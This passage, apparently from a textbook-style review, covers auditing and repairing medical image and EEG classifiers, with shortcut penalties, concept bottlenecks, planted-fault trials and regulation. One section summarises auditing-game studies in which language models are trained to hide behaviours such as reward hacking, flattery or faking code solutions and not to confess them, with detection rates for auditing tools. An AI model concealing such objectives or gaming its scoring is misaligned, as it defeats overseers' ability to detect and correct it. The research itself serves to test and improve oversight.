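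Labels also depend on choices unrelated to the audited network. When Dreyer and colleagues scored the accuracy of their labels on ImageNet-type networks, changing the vision-language model moved the score from 0.49 to 0.54. Wrapping each label in a phrase such as "photograph of a" raised the score from 0.50 to 0.54 for the best of these models. An older labelling method, CLIP-Dissect, reached 0.59 at its best setting. The preprint also labels what appears to be the same neuron, number 179, as long fur in one passage and as an Indian person in another. This may be a misprint, or the neuron may respond to both.

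Some errors may be systematic. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP's representation gives too much weight to text and faces, and SemanticLens uses models from the same family to label neurons. If a fish neuron's crops include the people holding the fish, such a model might label the neuron "person". A skin-lesion model trained on the same collections as the audited network could likewise share its blind spots.

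Dermatologists can check a sample of labels by looking at the crops without seeing the proposed names. They should start with the neurons most relevant to melanoma and include some that the model labelled valid, since a shortcut mislabelled as valid would otherwise go unchecked.

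## Building requirements into a model and repairing one that fails

When an audit finds that a melanoma classifier relies on ink, the developers have to change the model and test it again. If they know about the ink beforehand, they can constrain the model during training. For example, they can penalise it for using pixels that an expert has marked as irrelevant, or make it predict named concepts first and compute the diagnosis only from those.

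### Penalising the use of marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalise the input gradient, the quantity that the simplest attribution maps display. An expert sets $A_{nd} = 1$ if pixel $d$ of image $n$ should not matter, and 0 otherwise. With $\hat y_{nk}$ for the predicted probability of class $k$ and $\theta$ for the network's weights, training minimises

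$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2.$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second grows when a slight change to a marked pixel would change the predicted probabilities, and the third keeps the weights small. An image without marks adds nothing to the second term, so the expert doesn't have to mark every image.

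Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on data with planted shortcuts. They added a small grey square to pictures of handwritten digits. Its shade indicated the digit in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% on digits without squares, and adding the penalty brought the score back to 96%. They also joined measurements of iris flowers to unrelated measurements of breast tumours, so that the flower measurements predicted the diagnosis. When they removed the flower measurements from the test data, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% without the penalty but hardly changed with it.

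In a third test, two rules both gave the right answer, and the network always learned the same one. Switching it to the other rule took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

Developers can't choose $\lambda_1$ by validation accuracy, because the validation images contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size.

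They also describe a version that needs no marks from an expert. It trains a network, marks the inputs with the largest gradients, trains a second network that is penalised for using them, and repeats. An expert then chooses among the networks. On the digits, the second network already ignored the grey squares, though some later ones began to use them again. This version could help a clinic that doesn't suspect its network of using ink, if a dermatologist can tell which network relies on better evidence.

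### Why a zero gradient is not enough

The penalty controls the gradient only at the training images. Let $t$ be the amount of ink, and suppose every training photograph has either none ($t = 0$) or a full outline ($t = 1$). If the output depends on ink through

$$f(t) = 3t^2 - 2t^3, \qquad f'(t) = 6t - 6t^2,$$

the gradient is zero at both values and the penalty is zero. Yet adding the outline raises the output from 0 to 1.

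Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, prove for a simpler kind of model that the gradient penalty works across all inputs only if the model is very smooth, which can reduce its accuracy. They instead change the marked pixels during training and require the right answer anyway. With $m$ for the mask, $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication and $\kappa$ for the largest permitted change, the objective is

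$$\min_\theta \sum_n \Big\{ L\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon| \le \kappa} L\big(f(x_n + \epsilon \odot m_n), y_n\big) \Big\}.$$

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network. The trainer can instead average over random changes, search for a harmful change by following the gradient, or, for small networks only, calculate a guaranteed bound.

This approach weakens as the irrelevant region grows. Suppose each of $D$ irrelevant pixels equals the label, and one valid measurement equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Heo and colleagues show that a linear model trained with random changes gives the valid measurement a weight of $K/(K+D)$. For $K = 10$, the weight is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant pixels and 0.01 with 990. In a digit test where half of each picture revealed the answer, the gradient penalty alone reached 72.5% accuracy, the search for harmful changes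 alone reached 67.6%, and the two together reached 96.9%.

### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

A public collection of skin-lesion photographs contains a real shortcut, because about half of the benign images show a coloured patch and none of the malignant ones do. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used this collection to test a different penalty, CDEP. It splits the activations at each layer into a part that comes from the marked pixels and a part that comes from everything else. The final score is $\beta + \gamma$, where $\beta$ is the part due to the patch and $\gamma$ is the rest, and training penalises the size of $\beta$. CDEP needs little extra memory, whereas the gradient penalty more than doubles the memory required.

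On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for the ordinary network, 0.89 with CDEP and 0.75 with the gradient penalty, although memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches when training with the gradient penalty. The simplest repair, deleting every patched image from the training set, raised the AUC to 0.88 and so achieved about half of CDEP's small gain. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, report higher values for the same comparison but the same ranking, with 0.93 for the ordinary network, 0.95 for CDEP and 0.76 for the gradient penalty.

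Heo and colleagues used a smaller network on these photographs and reported accuracy for each group. The last column averages the two groups without patches.

| Training method | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Cancer | Average without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
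| Search for harmful changes | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

Every method cleared more of the benign lesions without patches but also missed more cancers. The share of cancers missed rose from 20% to 37% with the gradient penalty and to 30% with the best combination. Much of the apparent repair therefore replaced false alarms with missed cancers, and a developer could get a similar result by moving the referral threshold. An audit of a repaired model should report missed cancers separately.

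To avoid marking the patches by hand, Rieger and colleagues used a program that divided each image into regions and selected those whose colour differed from a typical Caucasian skin tone. But in photographs of patients with darker skin, the same filter could mark the skin itself as irrelevant.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the expert's concepts inside the network. One part, $q$, predicts the concepts from the image, and a second part, $h$, predicts the label from those values alone:

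$$\hat c = q(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat c).$$

This is the same structure as the ABCD score, except that a network learns to measure the concepts from labelled examples.

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two ways to train such a model. Independent training fits $q$ to the experts' concept labels and separately fits $h$ to predict the label from the true concepts. Joint training fits both together by minimising a combination of the concept error and the label error.

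A doctor can correct a concept and let the model recalculate. The invented lesion in the ABCD table has four colours and a score of 5.1. If $q$ detects only two colours, the score drops to 4.1 and the lesion counts as benign. If a dermatologist then corrects the count to four, the score returns to 5.1, which is in the suspicious range.

Koh and colleagues measured the effect of such corrections on a model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays. Correcting two concepts cut its root mean squared error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But corrections did not improve a jointly trained model that gave label accuracy far more weight than concept accuracy. They also helped less when $h$ was linear, even though the linear and nonlinear versions were about equally accurate before correction. A hospital that plans to rely on corrections therefore has to test them directly, with the doctors who will make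 them.

### Leakage through concept scores

A bottleneck model usually passes on a probability for each concept, and that probability can also contain information about something else, a problem called leakage. Suppose $q$ gives ragged borders a score of 0.9 when there is ink and 0.7 when there is none. Both scores are above 0.5, so the model identifies every ragged border correctly. But if $h$ computes $10(\hat c - 0.8)$, its output is $+1$ with ink and $-1$ without, so the diagnosis depends on the ink even though the model appears to use only the border.

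Joint training encourages leakage because it also adjusts $q$ to reduce the label error. If ink predicts the label, encoding it in the border score lowers the total loss. Leakage could also explain why corrections failed in Koh and colleagues' model, which was trained with a heavy weight on the label error. A doctor's correction replaces the score with a plain value for the concept, and that value lacks the extra information that $h$ has learned to use.

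Independent training fits $h$ only to true concept values, so $h$ can't learn to magnify the gap between 0.7 and 0.9. But $h$ still receives probabilities once the model is in use, so the ink still has some effect. With a weight of 2 on the border, the output would shift by 0.4. Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes this effect, but it also means treating a doubtful border like a certain one.

Neither remedy helps if $q$ uses ink to detect a ragged border. An auditor can test for both problems by removing the ink from photographs and checking whether any concept score changes. Comparing scores with diagnoses among lesions that dermatologists labelled alike is less conclusive, because a higher score may simply mean a more ragged border.

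### An EEG model that predicts only from selected evidence

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restricts an EEG classifier to chosen time segments and electrode channels rather than to concepts. A fixed pretrained network first turns the recording into a grid of activations with one cell per channel and segment. An added module gives each segment and each channel a gate between 0 and 1. It then computes two weighted averages, one over time and one over channels, and combines them into 64 numbers, which are the classifier's only input.

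Each average supplies an estimate of the 64 numbers and a variance that expresses its uncertainty. For each number, the precision (one divided by the variance) of the combined estimate is

$$\tau = 1 + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t^2} + \frac{\alpha_c}{\sigma_c^2},$$

where the 1 comes from a neutral starting estimate. The weights $\alpha$ prevent double counting, because both averages come from the same recording. If they contain identical information and both variances are 1, the correct precision is 2. Weights of 1 would give 3, and weights of 0.5 give 2. On the three public datasets, training settled on weights of about 0.5.

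The table gives balanced accuracy. The unrestricted version puts an ordinary linear classifier on the same pretrained network. Before testing, the team wrote down which scalp regions the gates should favour if the model used the signs clinicians know.

| Task | Unrestricted | Selected evidence only | Best of five other models | Expected regions favoured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal recording | 79.0% | 80.7% | 79.4% | Yes |
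| Type of event | 46.7% | 48.8% | 47.9% | No single prediction |
| Seizure | 74.2% | 76.4% | 61.7% | No |
| Stage of cognitive decline | 31.0% | 38.5% | 38.5% | No |
| Depression | 54.2% | 58.8% | 65.7% | Yes |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 56.8% | 58.0% | 64.2% | Yes |

A gate can look selective without mattering, for instance by showing the same pattern for every patient. Wang and colleagues therefore ran five separate tests of the path from the gates to the prediction:

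1. They restored or deleted segments and channels in order of gate value. For abnormal recordings, both rankings identified parts that mattered. For event types and seizures, the channel ranking was no better than useless, with scores of −0.003 and −0.010.
2. They dropped each average in turn. For abnormal recordings, this cost 22.6 points of performance for time and 30.1 for channels.
3. They set all the gates on one axis to the same value and varied it. If performance stays level, the gate values are irrelevant.
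4. They calculated how much each average contributed to the final estimate. The neutral starting estimate supplied 52–62%, so the restriction did limit the evidence that reached the classifier.
5. They measured how far the two averages disagreed. Disagreement was higher for correctly classified abnormal recordings, so it is not a warning of error.

The seizure model was accurate and had an explicit evidence path, but it did not favour the regions that clinicians would expect. The gates also come after the pretrained network. If that network has already mixed signals from several electrodes, a high gate value for one channel doesn't prove that the evidence came from that channel.

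### Repairs after a failed audit

A team with a finished model has four main options. All of them start from a named fault.

| Repair | What it needs | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Change the training data and retrain | A way to find the cue, or to add it to other images | Other cues that accompany it |
| Retrain only the last layer | Examples of each diagnosis with and without the cue | The cue, still encoded in the earlier layers |
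| Remove the cue's direction | Labels for the cue and access to the activations | Nonlinear traces of the cue |
| Train against inputs that break a concept rule | A correct rule, a detector for each concept, and retraining | Shortcuts that break no rule |

**Changing the data** was the repair that worked in the melanoma audit by Dreyer and colleagues, where pruning neurons did not. Deleting the patched photographs did nearly as well as CDEP, but it discarded half of the benign images. Heo and colleagues note that lesions with patches also tend to appear at a smaller scale, which a model could use as a cue even if it ignores the patch.

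Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson argued in 2022 that **retraining the last layer** is sufficient to protect a model against misleading correlations. The developer keeps the earlier layers and fits new final weights on data in which the misleading cue no longer predicts the label. In the toy network with output $0.8a_1 + 0.5a_2$, where $a_2$ measures hair, retraining moves the weight on $a_2$ towards zero if hair is equally common in both diagnoses and unrelated to pigment within each. The method takes little compute because it trains few weights, but it fails if one activation mixes hair and pigment inseparably. It also needs examples of every combination of cue and diagnosis. The skin-lesion collection has no malignant images with patches, so the developer would have to collect some or paste patches onto images of melanomas.

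**Removing a direction.** The developer makes the auditor's removal step a permanent part of the network. The earlier layers don't need retraining, but the repair has the same weaknesses as the removal test, including the loss of valid information that accompanies the cue.

**Training against broken rules.** Dankworth and Schwalbe have since tested their proposal to search for images that violate a rule relating concepts. They attach linear concept detectors to a trained network and write a rule such as "a red, octagonal sign is a stop sign". They then search for small pixel changes after which the network detects "red" and "octagonal" but not "stop sign". Finally, they retrain the network on the altered and original images, keeping the detectors fixed.

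In one experiment, the team marked pictures of traffic signs with a coloured rectangle that revealed the class. The table shows F1 scores on the original data. F1 combines precision and recall and ranges from 0 to 1. Ordinary adversarial training uses pixel changes that alter the predicted class, without referring to concepts.

| Network | No retraining | Ordinary adversarial training | Training against broken rules |
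|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Almost all of the improvement came from adversarial training of either kind. The rules added at most 0.02, which for ResNet-8 is less than the standard deviation between runs (0.04 to 0.05). The rule-trained networks were also usually less resistant to ordinary attacks. The rule-trained Vision Transformer scored 0.676 against these attacks, compared with 0.885 after ordinary adversarial training.

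Obeying the rule is weak evidence that a repair worked. A network that never detects an octagon can't violate a rule about octagons, and it may still be using the rectangle. The team therefore did not use rule compliance as its main measure. After any of these repairs, the auditor should repeat the failed test on new images.

### Should high-stakes decisions use interpretable models?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Wang and colleagues cite her paper to support building interpretability into the decision path, because an explanation produced afterwards may not reflect the computation behind the decision. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. Otherwise, the explanation is wrong for some patients, and the doctor can't tell which ones.

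Ross and colleagues recount the case of a model for prioritising pneumonia patients that learned to predict a lower risk for those with asthma, because the asthma patients in its training data had received better care. A doctor can see and question the asthma term in a model that adds up one term per feature, but in a deep network, someone would have to suspect the fault before writing a penalty or a test for it.

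Interpretable models are not always less accurate. McGill and colleagues' melanoma network did beat the coded ABCD features, but those features were crude. Singh and colleagues got the opposite result when predicting from fluorescence traces whether a cell would succeed in taking in material from outside. They used a neural network's attributions to design a wavelet, a short waveform for summarising signals, and fitted a linear model with 30 coefficients. The linear model's $R^2$, the share of variation explained, was about 10% higher than the network's 0.237, and it ran more than 200 times faster. Biologists could also see that the wavelet detected a build-up of fluorescence followed by a sharp drop. However, the developers needed a black box to find this model, since the same method reached an $R^2$ of only 0.231 without the network's guidance.

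The other reply is that some tasks have no adequate list of concepts. For example, a model restricted to the radiologists' grade in Pierson and colleagues' knee study would have missed features that predicted patients' pain. Wang and colleagues avoid needing a list by selecting times and places, but this shows a doctor where the evidence was, not what it was. Their restriction did not reduce accuracy compared with the linear classifier on the same network. Other models were still 6 to 7 points better for depression and cerebrovascular disease, though the restriction was not the only difference.

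These results don't show that interpretable models are generally less accurate, so a developer has to measure the difference for the task at hand. For melanoma, that means training a concept model and an unrestricted network on the same photographs, then comparing their accuracy on photographs from a clinic that supplied no training data.

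## How reliable audits are and what they can support

When an audit finds nothing, either the model is sound or the auditor's methods missed a fault. Researchers estimate how often auditors miss faults by planting a known fault in a model, confirming that the model has it, and counting how often auditors find it.

### Planted shortcuts in radiographs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, stamped a hospital tag on hand radiographs of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. In other models they planted stripes or a blurred background, and they repeated the tests on knee radiographs and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model had learned to link a cue with class $j$, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and measured how many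 moved to $j$:

$$\text{score} = \Pr\big[f(x \text{ with cue}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \ne j\big].$$

They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

This check is necessary because a classifier may not learn a planted shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes five pairings of a sound with a planted background. The classifiers showed signs of using the background in four of them. In the fifth, removing the clock from recordings of dogs made no significant difference, so an auditor who reported no clock shortcut would have been right.

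In the radiograph study, attribution maps highlighted the tag for both faulty and normal models. The researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. For bone age, gradient maps scored 0.65 for the faulty model and 0.56 for the normal model, which ignored the tag. On images without a tag, the two models' gradient maps differed, with a similarity of only 0.37. But an auditor usually has no normal model to compare with, and these images contain no tag to notice.

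TCAV, the concept-direction test, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, its scores for the faulty and normal models did not differ significantly. It failed to detect the blur even when they tested for it by name.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the table shows the median answer for faulty models.

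| Shown with the predictions | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people less willing to recommend a faulty model, but the only people who rejected it were those who had TCAV scores and knew what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this result is. It proposes a measure that compares all types of explanation on one scale, and argues that some explanations may reveal shortcuts nobody suspected.

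### Planted triggers in image classifiers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 faults in an ImageNet classifier, each linking a trigger to a wrong class. Four triggers were small patches, four were visual styles such as wood grain, and four were everyday objects. To plant a patch or a style, the researchers altered one training image in 3,000. For the objects, they changed only labels, so the network learned, for example, to label pictures containing a fork as cicadas. On new images, the patches worked 92–98% of the time, the styles 82–100% and the objects 31–43%.

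The researchers gave 16 attribution methods images that contained a patch, and most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector. They also tested nine methods that need no examples of the trigger and generate pictures of whatever drives the network towards a class. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. No method helped people choose correctly more than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Another 100 people who saw the pictures from all nine methods did best, though not by a significant margin. None of the methods worked reliably for style triggers.

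A real auditor has no list of eight options that includes the answer. An open search would probably have had a lower success rate.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues detected a hidden objective of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a model is scored). Four teams are too few to estimate a detection rate, and people can't replay a game once they know the answer.

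Sheshadri and colleagues instead used a language model as the auditor, which let them run 16 attempts for each combination of model and tool. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, combining 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, with two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. In each attempt, the auditor could chat with the model and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A separate model counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

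| Auditor's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and varied raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and varied user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and varied openings forced on the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, and activations pushed towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The average across tools was 51.3% for the easiest training method and 22.2% for the hardest. Honesty steering made audits worse because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then pursued.

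A tool can help by suggesting what the auditor should investigate. One model criticised proposed laws on AI but otherwise behaved normally. With chat alone, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 attempts. With sparse autoencoder features, it succeeded in 8, because features about regulation led it to ask about AI policy. But the auditor doesn't always follow up on such evidence. When a model faked solutions to programming problems, the features pointed to competitive programming, yet the auditor kept asking general questions about code.

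Newer tools have raised the scores. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report behaviours they have learned, reports a success rate of 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports 83–91% with an improved form of honesty steering, compared with 42–44% without steering. That test covered only models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which are easier to audit.

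### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Casper and colleagues warn that planting a fault tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so planted faults may be much easier to find than real ones. The way a fault is planted also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. One of their audit tools was a second language model that answers questions about activations. It led to the right answer in 41.1% of cases when researchers had trained the habit in directly, but in only 16.3% when a new model had picked up the habit by imitating another model's answers.

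Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained models to favour rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An automated auditor examined 163 of these models and identified the racial bias most successfully and the age bias least successfully. More realistic models were not consistently harder to audit. Among models with the racial bias, the activations of those that kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias. Among models with the gender bias, the activations of those that kept better conversational quality revealed less. Auditors therefore can't just lower results from planted faults by a fixed amount to account for how unrealistic the models are.

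A benchmark can also count a miss when the model rarely shows the behaviour that the audit was meant to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against criteria written in advance, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model did.

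Few trials use natural faults, because nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Would this change your answer?* by editing prompts and counting the results. For example, Gemma misread the function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the two inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma misread it in 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error.

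They then asked a language model to predict whether such edits would change a behaviour. Three tools that read activations, all successful in earlier auditing games, did not improve its predictions. This result makes it unsafe to assume that success with planted faults carries over to natural ones. It doesn't prove that the tools miss natural faults, because predicting the effect of a given edit is a different task from finding a fault.

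### How explanations can reduce the number of queries

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who can't see the model but can send inputs to its developer, who returns each prediction with an explanation. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one feature, such as ink. The model is sensitive if it gives different predictions for at least one pair of inputs that differ only in that feature.

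Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs. If 1% of all pairs would reveal the sensitivity, the auditor would need to test about 300, by the $3/n$ rule.

With the right explanation, one query can be enough. Suppose the model is a linear classifier that predicts melanoma when $w \cdot x + b$ is positive, and the explanation is a counterfactual $x'$, the nearest input with the other prediction. The shortest path to the boundary runs parallel to $w$, so

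$$x - x' = \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If a model has weights of 3 for pigment and 4 for ink, with $b = -5$, a lesion with $x = (3, 4)$ has its counterfactual at the boundary point $(0.6, 0.8)$. The amount of ink changes from 4 to 0.8, so the model uses ink. If the weight on ink were zero, the amount would not change.

Other explanations help less. Anchors, which describe regions of inputs that all get the same prediction, don't reduce the number of queries needed in the worst case, though typical anchors did reduce it in experiments. When a decision tree is explained by the path each input takes, the worst-case number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree.

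The one-query result assumes that the developer answers truthfully and finds the exact nearest counterfactual, and that the decision boundary is straight. A deep network's boundary is curved, so the counterfactual for one lesion may not change the ink even if the network uses ink to classify others.

### Explanations can raise confidence without raising accuracy

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) compared the diagnoses dermatologists made with ordinary AI support to those they made with AI support that included explanations. The explanations increased the dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system, but did not make the diagnoses significantly more accurate.

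That extra trust is dangerous when the model is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, though the difference between the two falls could be due to chance. The explanations highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, but this did not reliably alert the clinicians to the fault.

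When an explanation lists the most influential training images, a natural check is whether those images belong to the same class as the test image. Adebayo and colleagues found that a planted shortcut can improve the result of this check, which gives "illusory confidence" in a faulty model.

### From an audit result to a safety argument

A safety argument is a case that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with each claim linked to evidence. AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, is a method for building such an argument for a machine learning component in six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For the melanoma clinic, the scope would include the hazard that a patient with melanoma goes home without a referral. The requirement sheet contains testable limits based on this hazard. Audit results are used in the verification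 stage, where testers use data that the developers did not use. The deployment stage covers whether the results still hold once the clinic uses the model routinely.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate, such as a camera network that misses a pedestrian in low sunlight. A learned shortcut falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance specific to AI. In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues combined AMLAS with ISO 21448 in a full safety argument for a pedestrian-detection system tested in a simulator. The argument covers only the driving conditions they specified.

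Trials with planted faults indicate how much weight a clean audit deserves in such an argument. Let $p$ be the probability of a serious fault before the audit and $d$ the probability that the audit detects a fault that is present. If there are no false alarms, the probability that a fault remains after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 20%. With $d = 58\%$, the success rate of the best tool in the AuditBench table, a clean audit lowers the probability to about 10%. With $d = 22\%$, the average for the hardest models, a clean audit lowers it only to 16%. These detection rates come from language models, so a team auditing melanoma classifiers would need to plant faults in such classifiers to measure its own detection rate.

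### What regulators ask about internal logic

The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, which under Annex IV must include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its parameters. Developers must also supply signed and dated test reports. They could provide all this without knowing what any of a network's last 64 activations measures.

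These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate, which would normally include a melanoma classifier sold as a medical device.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends that developers describe the model's architecture, inputs, outputs, features and loss function, and report how well the model performs for relevant groups of patients. FDA guidance is not binding, and this draft does not require developers to test which features a decision relies on.

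### Access to weights and audits after an update

The best tools in AuditBench worked without the model's weights, but they required more control over its input and output than an ordinary chat window gives. Five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it by more than 3 points on those with the stronger training against confession. Access to the weights therefore adds little when auditors use these tools to search for unknown behaviours. It can be essential for checking a named requirement, as it is for the melanoma sheet's limit on using information about the clinic. Under Annex VII of the EU AI Act, an outside assessor can get access to the trained model only after other reasonable ways of checking it have proved insufficient.

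When a model is updated, auditors can use the version they have already audited as a reference. Szablewski and colleagues found that their tools generally worked better with a reference model. However, the comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share. Auditors should also recheck every requirement on the sheet, because changing only the random seed altered how much the BERT models relied on gender. They have to refit probes and concept directions too, because retraining can rearrange the activations. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) recommends recording the version and prompts of any AI agent that helps with an audit and re-evaluating the agent periodically, because a change in the agent can change which failures it finds.

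The EU AI Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification, and exempts changes that the developer specified in the original assessment. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 similarly lets developers seek advance approval for a plan that describes future changes and how they will test them.

### Outcome evidence and internal evidence

Some researchers think that good clinical results are sufficient. The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors already use effective treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and that demonstrated accuracy should count for more than an explanation. A clinical trial also measures the harm from faults no auditor thought to name, and includes doctors' reactions to the model. The low detection rates for planted faults support this view.

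But a trial measures performance only under its own conditions. In the ink and pigment example, a trial would find the ink model 95% accurate at the training hospital, but the model would be only 50% accurate at the new clinic. Monitoring results at the new clinic would reveal a drop that large quickly, but smaller drops take much longer to detect. Suppose a clinic sees 20 melanomas a year, and a new camera cuts the share the model catches from 90% to 80%. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 69 melanomas for an 80% chance of detecting the change, which would take more than three years. Some missed melanomas would also be discovered only after they had spread.

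Evidence about what the model relies on can shorten that delay. If an audit has shown that the model responds to the colour tint of one camera, the clinic knows to test the new camera before using it on patients. The audit can't predict how many melanomas the model would miss, so the clinic still has to measure that. Outcome evidence may be enough by itself unless the patients, equipment or habits will change. The clinic then needs both kinds of evidence, including new outcome measurements even if the audit finds no problems.

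Even under stable conditions, an average outcome can hide a fault, such as the network's reliance on the chest drain to detect collapsed lungs. A trial would expose that fault only if its designers analyzed untreated patients separately. An audit showing that the network relied on the drain would give them a reason to do so.
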